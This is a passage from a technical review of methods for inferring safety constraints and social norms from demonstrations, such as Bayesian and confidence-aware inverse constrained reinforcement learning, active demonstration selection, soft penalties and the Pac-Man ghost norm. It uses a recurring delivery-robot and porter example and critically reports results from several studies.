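
The benefit moved from the medium setting to the hard one, which is a reason to doubt that either result reflects a stable effect. The September gain of 12.2 percentage points on the hard setting came from ten training runs per method, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.2 to 21.8, but two sets of agents trained separately with the same settings differed by 8.2 points. The June paper also described its test scenarios as held out from training, but Tetteh and Fleming explained in September that the simulator converts their scenario numbers into ones used for training.

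They then tested whether the danger score could have caused the gain through λ. In another simulator, FormulaOne, the average danger score was 0.624, the reference level was 0.5 and η₂ was 0.01. The extra term was therefore about 0.001, while the cost typically differed from its limit by about 15. Replaying the recorded updates without the term changed λ by less than 0.0004. Averaging over a whole batch of episodes also discards the order of events, so even a perfect collision detector would have given no advance warning through λ.

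A separate test in FormulaOne looked at timing alone. It measured the chance that each score was higher at a step up to 40 steps before a collision than at other steps without contact. For a useful danger score, this chance should exceed 0.5. All 96 results, which covered two kinds of agent and several scores and time windows, fell between 0.149 and 0.497, so the danger score tended to be lower before a collision. These results don't rule out anticipation in MetaDrive, where timing was not measured.

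The June paper's main result was that the full method earned a return of 31.8 in FormulaOne while keeping the average cost within its limit. That return included the bonus from CLIP, and without the bonus it was 0.06. In September, none of 1,000 test episodes completed even the first of the route's seven stages. Agents with lower costs had mostly travelled less far. Less active driving may also explain part of the gain in MetaDrive's hard setting, where 28.6 per cent of episodes with CLIP had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2 per cent without it.

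### Finding out what a safety score measures

The scores changed before collisions, though they didn't rise. In October, Tetteh and Fleming investigated why in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026). They used recordings of agents that had never received the score, so it could not have influenced the driving. Across 130 collisions, the confidence value began to fall about 20 steps before contact.

CLIP may be detecting an approaching hazard. Or the score may fall because the car turns away from the scene in the captions, all eight of which describe a racing car on a track. A car that is off course is more likely to crash, so both explanations predict that the score falls before a crash. Tetteh and Fleming changed one thing at a time to distinguish between them. The figures below are changes in the score before contact, in standard deviations, with negative figures for falls.

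| Test | What it isolates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare near and distant hazards | Whether a visible hazard causes the fall | −0.34 when near, −1.37 when distant |
| Negate the four safe captions | Whether the meaning of the captions matters | −0.51, against −0.53 originally |
| Use captions about unrelated scenes | Whether the scene they describe matters | +0.44 |
| Show the same moments from other cameras | Whether the signal depends on the view | −0.45 from the car, −0.05 to −0.14 from elsewhere |

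The first row is the opposite of what a hazard detector should produce, although the difference between the two figures was not formally tested. The results for the captions are similar. Changing a caption to say that the car is *not* driving safely left the fall almost unchanged, while replacing the racetrack with something else reversed it. A score based only on what all eight captions have in common kept 73 per cent of the effect.

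CLIP's text representation could barely separate the two groups of captions. The average similarity between a safe caption and a danger caption was 0.883, the same as between two safe captions. With two captions that differed more, the danger score did rise before contact. It also rose with the original eight captions and a larger version of CLIP. It is still unclear whether the larger version was responding to hazards, because the tests of hazards and caption meaning used the smaller one. The useful camera view also changed between simulators, and in one, only overhead views worked.

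Finally, Tetteh and Fleming tested the benefit to the agent. They trained new agents in MetaDrive's hard setting and, for some, fixed the confidence at 0.85 whatever the camera showed. These agents had catastrophes in 17.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 19.2 per cent with the real confidence value and 28.1 per cent without CLIP. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. The gain therefore did not depend on the confidence responding to the road, and an engineer who looked only at the collision rate would have wrongly concluded that CLIP was detecting danger.

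All three studies are by the same two researchers and use only a few simulators, so they don't show that every vision-language safety score fails this way. Anyone who plans to use such a score can still check it in two easy ways, by negating the captions and by replacing the confidence with its average. These scores also use no demonstrations. Whoever writes the captions decides what counts as danger, and a delivery robot couldn't learn from a caption about collisions whether the porter treats the laboratory as forbidden.

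### Constraints for language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as paying invoices or changing settings on a phone. Its user may find it easier to demonstrate limits than to list them. For example, a manager may want an assistant that handles the accounts but never opens personnel files.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, adapted CoCoRL's flat-sided safe set to language models. They use the model's internal activations as features f and learn several flat boundaries, each of the form

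φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ

where φₖ is a list of weights and ξₖ a threshold. A text counts as safe if it satisfies every inequality. If a response is about to leave the safe region, the program makes a small change to the activations to bring it back.

Building the set directly from demonstrations, as CoCoRL does, is impractical with so many features. Chen and colleagues instead train the boundaries on texts labelled safe or unsafe, so their method, unlike CoCoRL, needs unsafe examples. For three language models, the boundaries classified 91.2, 90.8 and 84.0 per cent of test texts correctly, compared with 97.3, 92.9 and 87.6 per cent for an ordinary neural network of equal size. The separate boundaries are easier to interpret, because different ones tend to respond to different kinds of unsafe content. But these results don't measure constraint inference from demonstrations, because the training data are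 labelled texts rather than recordings of an agent choosing what to do.

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) is closer to the problem. It sets out a framework for learning constraints from demonstrations and keeps them separate from the task reward. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that inferred constraints from recordings of a language-model agent working on a computer or phone and then measured how often the agent broke them. In a related phone experiment, GRACE trained a vision-language agent on three clock tasks using rewards learned from people's recordings, but it inferred goals rather than prohibitions.

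Such a study would need recordings of tasks where using the personnel files would be a shortcut, such as finding an employee's bank details, because an assistant that only pays invoices may have no use for those files.

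## Measuring uncertainty and choosing the next demonstration

The porter's trip down the corridor makes a ban on the laboratory more likely, but not certain. A learner that returns only its best guess leaves out this uncertainty. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the laboratory is off limits, and that breaking the ban does 100 points of damage. The best guess is that there is no ban, so a robot acting on that guess takes the short cut, which saves 1 point per trip but causes an expected 25 points of damage. A robot that accounted for the 25 per cent chance of a ban would take the corridor.

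A list of inferred bans has the same defect. The list that McPherson and colleagues obtained includes a false sixth ban, with nothing to distinguish it from the real ones.

### Randomness and ignorance

Two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. The goods lift from the earlier example sticks half the time. After a thousand recorded trips, an engineer would know that rate very accurately but still couldn't predict whether the lift will stick tomorrow. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and planning for both outcomes is the way to handle it. The doubt about whether the laboratory rule exists is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing data, which someone in the building could probably supply.

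With one or two demonstrations, most of the uncertainty about a constraint is epistemic, meaning more data can reduce it, so it is worth measuring before deciding whether to collect more.

### The calculation for the laboratory

Bayes' rule gives the size of the doubt:

odds of a ban after the trip = odds before the trip × likelihood ratio

For β = 1, each corridor trip multiplies the odds of a ban by the earlier likelihood ratio of 2.99. If the chance of a ban is initially 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, one trip raises it to 25 per cent and a second raises it to 50 per cent.

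Both inputs to this calculation are judgements, and they affect the answer more than the second trip does. The table gives the probability of a ban after one trip and, in brackets, after two.

| Probability before any trip | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% (4%) | 3% (8%) | 17% (80%) |
| 10% | 18% (31%) | 25% (50%) | 69% (98%) |
| 50% | 67% (80%) | 75% (90%) | 95% (99.8%) |

An engineer who is unsure of β can average over it, but has to average the probabilities of the trip under each value of β, not the resulting chances of a ban. If β is equally likely to be 1 or 3, one trip raises the chance of a ban from 10 to 39 per cent, and a second raises it to 72 per cent. Averaging the two chances in the table would give 47 per cent after one trip. This is too high because, if there is no ban, a trip down the corridor suggests a less careful porter, which makes β = 1 more likely.

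The answer also depends on which explanations the engineer includes. The corridor trip has a probability of 0.73 if the heavy doors are banned, and 0.58 if the porter merely dislikes them and counts them as a penalty of 2 points. One trip therefore favours the ban by a ratio of only 1.27, so the choice between the two explanations still depends mostly on the prior.

The full calculation does not conclude as readily as maximum likelihood that the yard is off limits. Suppose the laboratory and the yard each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being off limits.

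| Bans | Before any trip | After one trip | After two trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 66.5% | 42.9% |
| Laboratory only | 9.0% | 22.1% | 42.5% |
| Yard only | 9.0% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Both | 1.0% | 3.4% | 8.8% |

The explanation that both places are banned fits one trip perfectly, but its probability ends up at only 3.4 per cent because it was unlikely to begin with. The total probability that the yard is banned rises from 10 to 11.5 per cent.

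### Sampling the possible constraints

Larger buildings have too many combinations of bans to list in a table. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) instead estimate the distribution by sampling from it. The simplest sampler of this kind works as follows.

1. Start with any set of bans that permits the demonstration.
2. Propose a small change, such as adding or removing one ban.
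3. Divide the new set's prior probability times likelihood by the old set's.
4. Accept the change if the result is at least 1. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the result.
5. Record the current set and return to step 2.

When the current set has no bans, a proposal to ban the laboratory has a ratio of 0.33, so the sampler accepts it a third of the time. Over a long run, the share of recorded sets that include each ban approaches that ban's probability in the table. Step 3 takes the most computation because the likelihood of a trip depends on every route the new bans leave open, so the program has to solve a new planning problem for each new set.

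In *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar say their method can use partial trajectories, and even separate state-action pairs that do not form a sequence. They say it also handles imperfect demonstrators and random outcomes. Using partial trajectories helps when a recording is damaged. If the camera caught only the porter's choice at the dock, the likelihood ratio would still be 2.99, because the porter had no real alternatives during the rest of the trip.

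The method works only with discrete states and actions. For larger problems, Papadimitriou and colleagues propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints separately in parts of the environment and then combines them. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from rankings of demonstrations. Knowing which of two recordings the user prefers may be more informative than either recording alone.

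### A distribution for each state and action

Sampling sets of bans is impractical for a robot with 100 continuous measurements. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) extended the feasibility network to represent uncertainty. Their method, VICRL, gives each state-action pair two numbers, a and b, which define a Beta distribution over the probability that the action is allowed, rather than a single estimate of that probability.

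A Beta distribution with parameters a and b covers values from 0 to 1 and has an average of a / (a + b). With a = b = 1, every value is equally likely. With a = b = 50, nearly all the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Both have an average of 0.5, so a network with a single output would give 0.5 in both cases. If feasibility means the share of people who would accept an action, the second distribution means that people are split about evenly, while the first means that the learner does not know what the share is.

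Computing the exact distribution is intractable for a large network, so VICRL fits an approximation. Training maximises

average log-likelihood of the demonstrations − KL divergence from the prior

The first term favours constraints that explain the demonstrations, and the second penalises moving the distribution far from the prior without evidence. During training, the agent must satisfy constraints sampled from the distribution, so it is more cautious where the samples disagree.

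Liu, Luo and colleagues compared VICRL with a maximum entropy method that learns a single constraint. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the trained agent broke the true constraint, and the average reward it earned before any violation.

| Task | Violations, single constraint | Violations, VICRL | Reward, single constraint | Reward, VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40 | 0 | 3,020 | 3,810 |
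| Ant | 0 | 2 | 8,550 | 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 73 | 39 | 1.02 | 6.64 |
| Walker | 19 | 7 | 127 | 93.4 |
| Swimmer | 88 | 59 | 63.7 | 191 |
| Motorway, speed limit | 31 | 24 | 0.97 | −0.90 |
| Motorway, minimum gap | 41 | 31 | 2.15 | 4.60 |

VICRL broke the constraint less often in six of the seven tasks, but a violation rate of 59 per cent for the swimmer or 31 per cent for the motorway gap is far too high for a safety rule. The comparison also does not show how much representing uncertainty helped, because the two methods discourage unnecessary constraints in different ways.

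When the researchers added noise to the robots' movements, the methods generally still worked until the noise became large. Moderate noise even reduced violations for two methods that learn a single constraint, because it made the constraints they learned stricter. A low violation rate in a noisy simulator may therefore come from an overly strict constraint.

### A constraint at a chosen confidence

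Given a distribution over constraints, the user must still decide which constraint the robot should obey. Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the average is a poor choice because it may be less strict than the true constraint. Their method, CA-ICRL, takes a confidence level λ from the user and is designed to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with probability λ.

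In the table of bans above, having no bans after one trip is strict enough with probability 66.5 per cent, the chance that no ban exists. Banning the laboratory is strict enough with probability 88.6 per cent. A user who asks for 80 per cent confidence therefore gets a ban on the laboratory, and one who asks for 90 per cent gets a ban on the yard as well. A second corridor trip does not relax these bans, but a trip to the gatehouse through the yard does, because it proves that the yard is allowed.

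For larger problems, CA-ICRL again uses a Beta distribution, but for the feasibility of a whole trajectory. A network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and outputs two fractions, which act as partial counts of evidence that the trajectory is allowed or forbidden. These counts determine the distribution's parameters, a and b. The program then uses a low quantile of the distribution instead of its average. This quantile is the value that the true feasibility exceeds with probability λ.

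If every demonstration counts fully in favour of a trajectory and the starting distribution is flat, the quantile after n demonstrations is (1 − λ) raised to the power 1 / (n + 1).

| Supporting demonstrations | Average feasibility | Value used at 70% confidence | Value used at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

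With one demonstration and 90 per cent confidence, even an exact copy of the demonstrated trajectory gets a feasibility of only 0.32. The robot can do very little under such a constraint, and this signals to the user that there isn't enough data. The user sets the minimum reward the robot must earn. If the best policy under the cautious constraint earns less, the user either collects more demonstrations or accepts lower confidence.

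The amount of data needed therefore depends on the reward required. In the delivery task, a user who accepts 9 points needs only the one trip, because the corridor is open under every possible set of bans. A user who needs 10 points also has to find out whether the laboratory is banned.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on noisy versions of the same five robots and on the two motorway tasks, repeating each experiment 50 times. At 70 per cent confidence, the violation rate fell below 30 per cent during training for every robot except the pendulum. In the Walker task at 80 per cent confidence, the violation rate fell below 20 per cent with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30 to 90 per cent reduced both violations and reward.

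These violation rates are only indirect evidence for the claimed confidence. If the true minimum gap is 20 metres, a learned gap of 19 is too loose, yet the violation rate would be only 10 per cent if the trained driver came that close in one run out of ten. CA-ICRL also assumes infallible demonstrators and, according to the paper, cannot guarantee a policy free of violations. The smallest comparison used 100 demonstrations, so it gives no evidence that the network could learn from one or two which trajectories are similar.

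### Which demonstration to request

When the porter is available for one more recording, an engineer can compare the possible requests by their expected information gain. This is how much each request would reduce the uncertainty on average. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. After one corridor trip, the 25 per cent chance of a ban corresponds to 0.81 bits.

The engineer could ask the porter to repeat the office trip, to make it while repairs raise the corridor's cost from 3 to 5, or to go to the gatehouse, or could just ask about the rule. The laboratory is only the second-best route to the gatehouse. In the table, β = 1 and porters are assumed never to break a ban.

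| Request | Chance of using the laboratory if allowed | Chance of a ban if the porter avoids it | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatehouse trip | 24% | 31% | 0.09 |
| Same office trip | 67% | 50% | 0.31 |
| Office trip during repairs | 84% | 68% | 0.48 |
| Truthful answer to a question | – | – | 0.81 |

The best trip is the one on which obeying the ban would inconvenience the porter most. This resembles the earlier problem of choosing the most informative demonstrations, but the learner now has to choose without knowing the answer.

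Bajgar, Gould and colleagues developed this approach for learning rewards. In most earlier methods, the demonstrator gave a single action in a single state. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses requests for longer trajectories and proposes an efficient approximation of the expected gain. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active IRL* (2025) presents two formulas for choosing demonstrations. The first measures information about the reward itself. The second measures only the information needed to find a policy that is very probably close to the best one. If the robot will never face repairs, for instance, it does not need to know whether the laboratory has a penalty of 3 or 6. The researchers proved bounds on the number of demonstrations the second formula requires, even when the demonstrator is imperfect, and tested both formulas on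 simulated grids.

### Routes that touch the boundary

For obstacles in continuous space, the best demonstration to request is one whose path touches the least certain part of the boundary. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose the next demonstration's start and goal to produce such a path. They assume the demonstrator moves smoothly and takes a locally shortest route, so a bend in open space suggests an obstacle.

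Their program first uses the KKT conditions to find the points where the demonstrator was touching an unknown constraint, and estimates which way the constraint's boundary faces at each point. It fits a Gaussian process to these points. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions that gives a prediction everywhere, with more uncertainty further from the data. The program then repeats the following steps.

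1. Draw several possible constraints from the Gaussian process.
2. On the boundary of each one, find the most uncertain point.
3. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted route should brush against the boundary there.
4. Obtain the demonstrations and fit the Gaussian process again.

A boundary can bulge towards the robot or curve away from it, and each shape requires a different placement of the demonstration. Since the shape is unknown, the program tries both and requests up to two demonstrations for each constraint it draws.

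Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. The table shows the percentage of test points that each method correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated system | Random requests | Active requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle | 97.88 | 99.96 |
| Wheeled robot, second obstacle | 99.12 | 100 |
| Wheeled robot, third obstacle | 94.92 | 99.56 |
| Quadcopter | 94.23 | 99.19 |

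For the third obstacle, the share of errors fell from 5.1 to 0.4 per cent. Most of the remaining difference was near the boundaries, where mistakes are most likely to cause a collision. Qiu and colleagues describe their dataset as substantially smaller than those of earlier methods. They report accuracy after each round of requests, but not how many demonstrations the method saves.

Someone using the method with real people should also check that each requested starting point is safe before passing the request on. In one of the two placements, the settings allow a starting point with only a 30 per cent chance of being safe, by the learner's estimate. This is harmless in the simulations, where a program generates the demonstrations, but it could endanger a person.

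### Environments that expose the reward

When the reward is unknown, the engineer can change the environment instead of the start and goal, as with the afternoon trip in the reception desk example. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing among many such environments.

They measure the information in an environment by how sharply the best policy would change if the reward changed slightly. For a choice between two routes at β = 1, the information about their difference in value is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the first route. In the morning, the porter goes to reception with probability 0.982, so a trip provides 0.018 units. If the porter were equally likely to take either route, a trip would provide 0.25 units, about 14 times as much. The program compares the information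 each environment would provide with the information the learner already has, and requests a demonstration where the gain is largest.

These calculations depend on the learner's current estimate of the reward, which is unreliable at first, so the full method begins with a warm-up that cycles through the environments. Villin and colleagues also tested a version without the warm-up.

In the main test, the learner could choose among 100 small mazes with the same rewards but different walls. A learner that cycled through the mazes needed 100 demonstrations, one per maze. Judged by each method's worst maze, the version without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations, and the full method with about 60. The proven guarantee covers only the full method, not the version without a warm-up.

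Villin and colleagues also tested each method using two sets of ten artificial environments. The environments in the first set all differed strongly from one another, while the second set had some similar environments and some unusual ones. For each set, they trained each method on 100 demonstrations, then tested it on 1,000 new environments. The figures below are 100 times the loss in the worst new environment, so lower is better.

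| How the method collected demonstrations | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, learning a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copying actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most when some environments were much more alike than others, because cycling through them wasted demonstrations on the similar ones. Active choice had no advantage when all the environments revealed the same information. The last two rows show that a reward learned from a single environment can transfer worse than copied behaviour.

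The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable cells had the same reward. A person in an unsolvable maze might stop, search for a way out or complain, and the learner would wrongly treat any of these as evidence about the reward. The method also needs a known list of features and a known β, and Villin and colleagues tested it only on small simulated tasks. Even its best result used 20 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues also describe a version for someone who can book the porter only once, which chooses all the environments before the first demonstration.

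### Caution, another demonstration or a question

If there is a 25 per cent chance that the laboratory is banned, the robot should take the corridor when wrongly entering the laboratory would do more than 4 points of damage, because the expected damage then exceeds the 1-point detour. This caution loses little over a few trips. Over 200 trips, however, a 75 per cent chance of wasting a point each time gives an expected loss of 150 points, so a reliable answer about the rule is worth up to 150 points of somebody's time.

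Another demonstration is worth less. If the damage would be 100 points, the robot will change its route only if it sees the porter use the laboratory. The chance of that is 63 per cent during repairs and 50 per cent on an ordinary day, so a recording made during repairs is worth about 127 points and one made on an ordinary day is worth about 100. If the robot will make only ten more trips, the repairs recording is worth about 6 points, and it probably makes sense to take the corridor without asking anyone.

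The value of asking a question depends on who answers it. Suppose the porter is wrong about such rules 5 per cent of the time and replies that the laboratory is open to everyone. The chance of a ban falls to 1.7 per cent, but the expected damage from the short cut is still 1.7 points per trip, which is more than the robot loses by taking the detour. The robot should stay in the corridor until someone who knows the rules better, such as the laboratory's manager, confirms the answer.

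A question also covers only the possibilities the engineer has thought of. An engineer who asks about the laboratory will not learn that the porter avoids the lift lobby at lunchtime, but a recording made at noon might show it. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words; the drivers, for example, could not say how they weighed speed against distance. In such cases the engineer can show the porter a planned route on a map and ask whether anything is wrong with it, a question that is easier to answer than a request to list every rule.

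## Learning ethical and social norms from behaviour

Suppose the laboratory's manager confirms that staff should not use the laboratory as a short cut. A week later, the porter runs through it with urgently needed medicine, and the manager holds the door open. The rule is a norm, a standard that people expect one another to follow, and it allows exceptions that a physical danger such as a live wire does not. A learner that treats the rule as a physical limit will wrongly rule out the porter's short cut.

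People break norms for good reasons and apply them differently in different places. A porter may shout across the loading dock but not outside an examination room. Some norms depend on what has already happened, as when someone may enter an office only after knocking. Norms can also conflict. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, discuss someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and comes across a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise still counts, so the person owes the friend an apology afterwards. In other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare, so a fixed ranking of norms would sometimes give the wrong answer.

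### Learning what a violation costs

A method that learns hard bans has to drop a ban as soon as one demonstration breaks it. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, learn a penalty for each kind of violation instead. Their method, MESC-IRL, starts from a nominal model and assumes that

demonstrator's reward = known reward − penalties

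The penalties are a weighted sum of features, and the program learns the weights with maximum entropy IRL.

If the data contain no violations, such a penalty can grow without limit, as it did after the corridor trip. A justified violation prevents this. Suppose each move loses the porter 5 points instead of 1 when the parcel is urgent, so the short cut saves 5 points instead of 1. The porter takes an ordinary parcel by the corridor and an urgent one through the laboratory. If the porter is a perfect optimiser, the penalty for a laboratory visit must be between 1 and 5 points. Under the maximum entropy model with β = 1, the most likely penalty is 3.

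The calculation works only if the known reward accounts for urgency. If nobody recorded which parcel was urgent, the porter has simply used each route once, and the most likely penalty is 1, the value that makes the routes equally attractive.

A person therefore still has to supply the right features. Glazier and colleagues used 92: one for each of the 81 cells in a grid, eight for the directions of movement, and three for the colour of a cell (blue, green or none). The penalties are added together, so a rule that applies only during examinations needs separate features for examination time. If every penalty could depend on any combination of ten yes-or-no circumstances, the 92 features would become more than 94,000. MESC-IRL also needs a model of the environment and a known reward.

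To compare penalties between environments, the program converts each into a number between 0 and 1:

probability of a constraint = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ) / σ))

Here σ is a pooled standard deviation of the rewards with and without the penalties. A penalty of σ gives 0.5, a penalty of 3σ gives 0.88, and no penalty gives 0.27. The result is a rescaled penalty rather than a Bayesian posterior probability, because the formula omits the rule's prior plausibility and the number of demonstrations.

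Glazier and colleagues first repeated Scobee and Sastry's grid test. When they counted every learned probability of at least 0.6 as a ban, MESC-IRL did about as well as the greedy algorithm or better. They then generated random grids with six blue cells, six green cells and six individually penalised cells, where one move in ten was replaced by a random one. MESC-IRL almost never inferred a constraint where none existed, even with few demonstrations. However, an error counted only if the learned probability exceeded the true one by more than a set margin, and the best results used a margin of 0.2.

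In these tests, breaking any rule lost the demonstrator 50 points, and a straight move lost 4. A demonstrator would deliberately break a rule only to save more than 12 moves, so most violations in the data probably came from failed moves. The results are therefore weak evidence that MESC-IRL can distinguish a minor rule from a serious one, or a justified violation from an accidental one.

A last test moved the colours, the penalised cells, the start and the goal. The program had already learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on the old grid, and it now received 50 more on the new one. On average over 50 grids, it reached a higher reward, and reached it sooner, when it started from the old penalties than when it started from scratch. A penalty on blue cells can carry over because blue means the same thing in both grids, but a penalty on one particular cell cannot.

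### Weighing rules against reward

In an earlier paper on the same method, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) wanted an agent that decides more as people do, including in ways that are not strictly rational. Instead of having the agent maximise reward minus these penalties, they gave it two policies, one that ignores the learned rules and one that takes them into account. They combined the two using multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person attends to one aspect of a choice at a time while preferences build up. At each place in the grid, the agent does the following.

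1. Score every action twice, by its probability under each policy.
2. Pick one of the two scores at random. A weight set by the user determines how often each comes up.
3. Add to each action's running total its advantage over the average of the other actions on that score. Similar actions also pull down each other's totals.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or until one total reaches a threshold, and take the leading action.

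The result can differ from a plain weighted average. Suppose the policy that ignores the rules gives the laboratory, corridor and yard probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the other policy gives them 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Any weighted average of the two gives the corridor 1/3 and gives either the laboratory or the yard at least 1/3. Glazier and colleagues point out that people often favour the middle option in such cases, which is called the compromise effect, and that the theory can reproduce it.

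They compared the two ways of combining policies on 100 random grids, with 200 demonstrations for each grid and weights varied in steps of 0.1. The agent that used the theory took shorter paths, broke fewer rules and stayed closer to the demonstrations, especially when the rules had a high weight.

But a program generated those demonstrations by following the optimal policy for each grid, and staying close to an optimal policy doesn't show that an agent decides like a person. The study had no human participants, so the claim that the trade-offs are human-like rests on earlier psychological research into the theory. The user also sets the weight between the two policies, so the demonstrations determine the rules but not how much priority the agent gives them.

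### Limiting the average number of violations

Another way to tolerate occasional violations is to limit how many there are on average. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) learn limits of this kind, such as using no more than 3 units of energy per run on average.

Penalties and limits lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose one parcel in ten is urgent, and the porter uses the laboratory only for those. A penalty of 3 points per visit and a limit of one visit per ten trips both fit this behaviour. If urgent parcels become twice as common, a robot with the penalty still takes them all through the laboratory, while a robot with the limit has to send half of them by the corridor. If only one parcel in fifty is urgent, the robot with the limit will use its spare visits to save a move on ordinary trips.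 A penalty therefore describes a norm about urgency better, while a limit is better for a norm about totals, such as how much noise a household makes in a week.

Gaurav and colleagues fix the limit in advance, because doubling both the limit and the costs would change nothing, and learn the cost of each state and action. Their program alternates between training a policy and adjusting the costs, as Kim and colleagues' procedure does, but for a single task. Each adjustment raises the costs of the policies found so far as much as possible while keeping the demonstrator within the limit, so every policy that differs from the demonstrator's eventually exceeds the limit. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the process ends with the demonstrator's behaviour if only one policy earns the demonstrator's reward. The version they ran adjusts the costs with an easier calculation and does not have this guarantee.

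The metric is the mean squared error between the learned and true constraints, so lower is better. The comparison methods are Malik and colleagues' feasibility network and a version of GAIL that uses the known reward.

| Task | GAIL | Feasibility network | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grid | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Second grid | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Pole balancing, moving right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
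| Pole balancing, middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Gaurav and colleagues mostly kept the published settings for the feasibility network and suggest the network may need more careful tuning for each constraint, so the gap could be smaller with better tuning.

An average is hard to estimate from one or two trips. If the porter enters the laboratory on one trip in ten, two trips will include no visit 81 per cent of the time. An engineer would need 29 trips without a visit to rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence.

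### Pac-Man and the ghosts

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) tried to teach an agent to follow a norm that reduces its reward. In the video game Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a special capsule makes the ghosts "scared" for a short time, when the player can eat them for 200 points each. The norm was not to eat ghosts, and the agent had to infer it from 100 demonstrations.

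Noothigattu and colleagues produced the demonstrations with a program trained on the game's own score plus a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. They made 3 per cent of its moves random to imitate human error. They then applied Abbeel and Ng's form of IRL with four features: dots eaten, winning, ghosts eaten and losing. As a check, they also applied it to demonstrations of play aimed only at a high score. The table shows each set of learned weights scaled to the same overall size as the game's own rewards.

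| Event | Game score | Learned from high-scoring play | Learned from ghost-avoiding play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Winning | 500 | 122 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 249 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −837 | −225 |

The weight on eating a ghost changed sign, as it should. The other weights also changed, although the demonstrators in both cases had the same reasons to win and avoid losing.

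The researchers then trained two policies. The reward-seeking policy used the game's score and averaged 1,676 points out of about 2,170 possible. The norm-following policy used the weights in the last column. It averaged 1,269 points, close to the 1,370 available without eating ghosts, and ate about three ghosts in 100 games.

A third program, the orchestrator, chooses between these policies at every step. It is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which of a few options pays best in each situation. It receives only one fact about the game, the distance to the nearest scared ghost, and learns from a mixed reward:

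λ × (value under the learned weights) + (1 − λ) × (value under the game's score)

With moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the norm-following policy whenever a ghost was scared and the reward-seeking policy the rest of the time. This division is sensible because the agent can break the norm only while a ghost is scared. An observer can also see which policy the agent is using at any moment.

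The researchers, however, chose the value of λ. Below 0.215 the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. Eating a ghost is worth 200 points in the game and −930 under the learned weights, so the immediate gains and losses cancel at λ = 200/1,130, or about 0.18, which is close to the observed threshold. The orchestrator also counts future rewards, which probably explains the difference. Since every ghost is worth the same, the agent has no reason to make exceptions, and its behaviour changes all at once.

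Glazier and colleagues object that this design does not produce a separate list of constraints that could be used in another environment. The design also relied on someone having already chosen "ghosts eaten" as one of the four features. Noothigattu and colleagues left two problems for future work: learning without hand-crafted features and learning from just one or two demonstrations.

### Rules about order and history

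A porter should knock before entering an office. A reward that depends only on the number of knocks and the number of entries cannot distinguish knocking and then entering from entering and then knocking, whatever its weights, because both sequences contain one knock and one entry.

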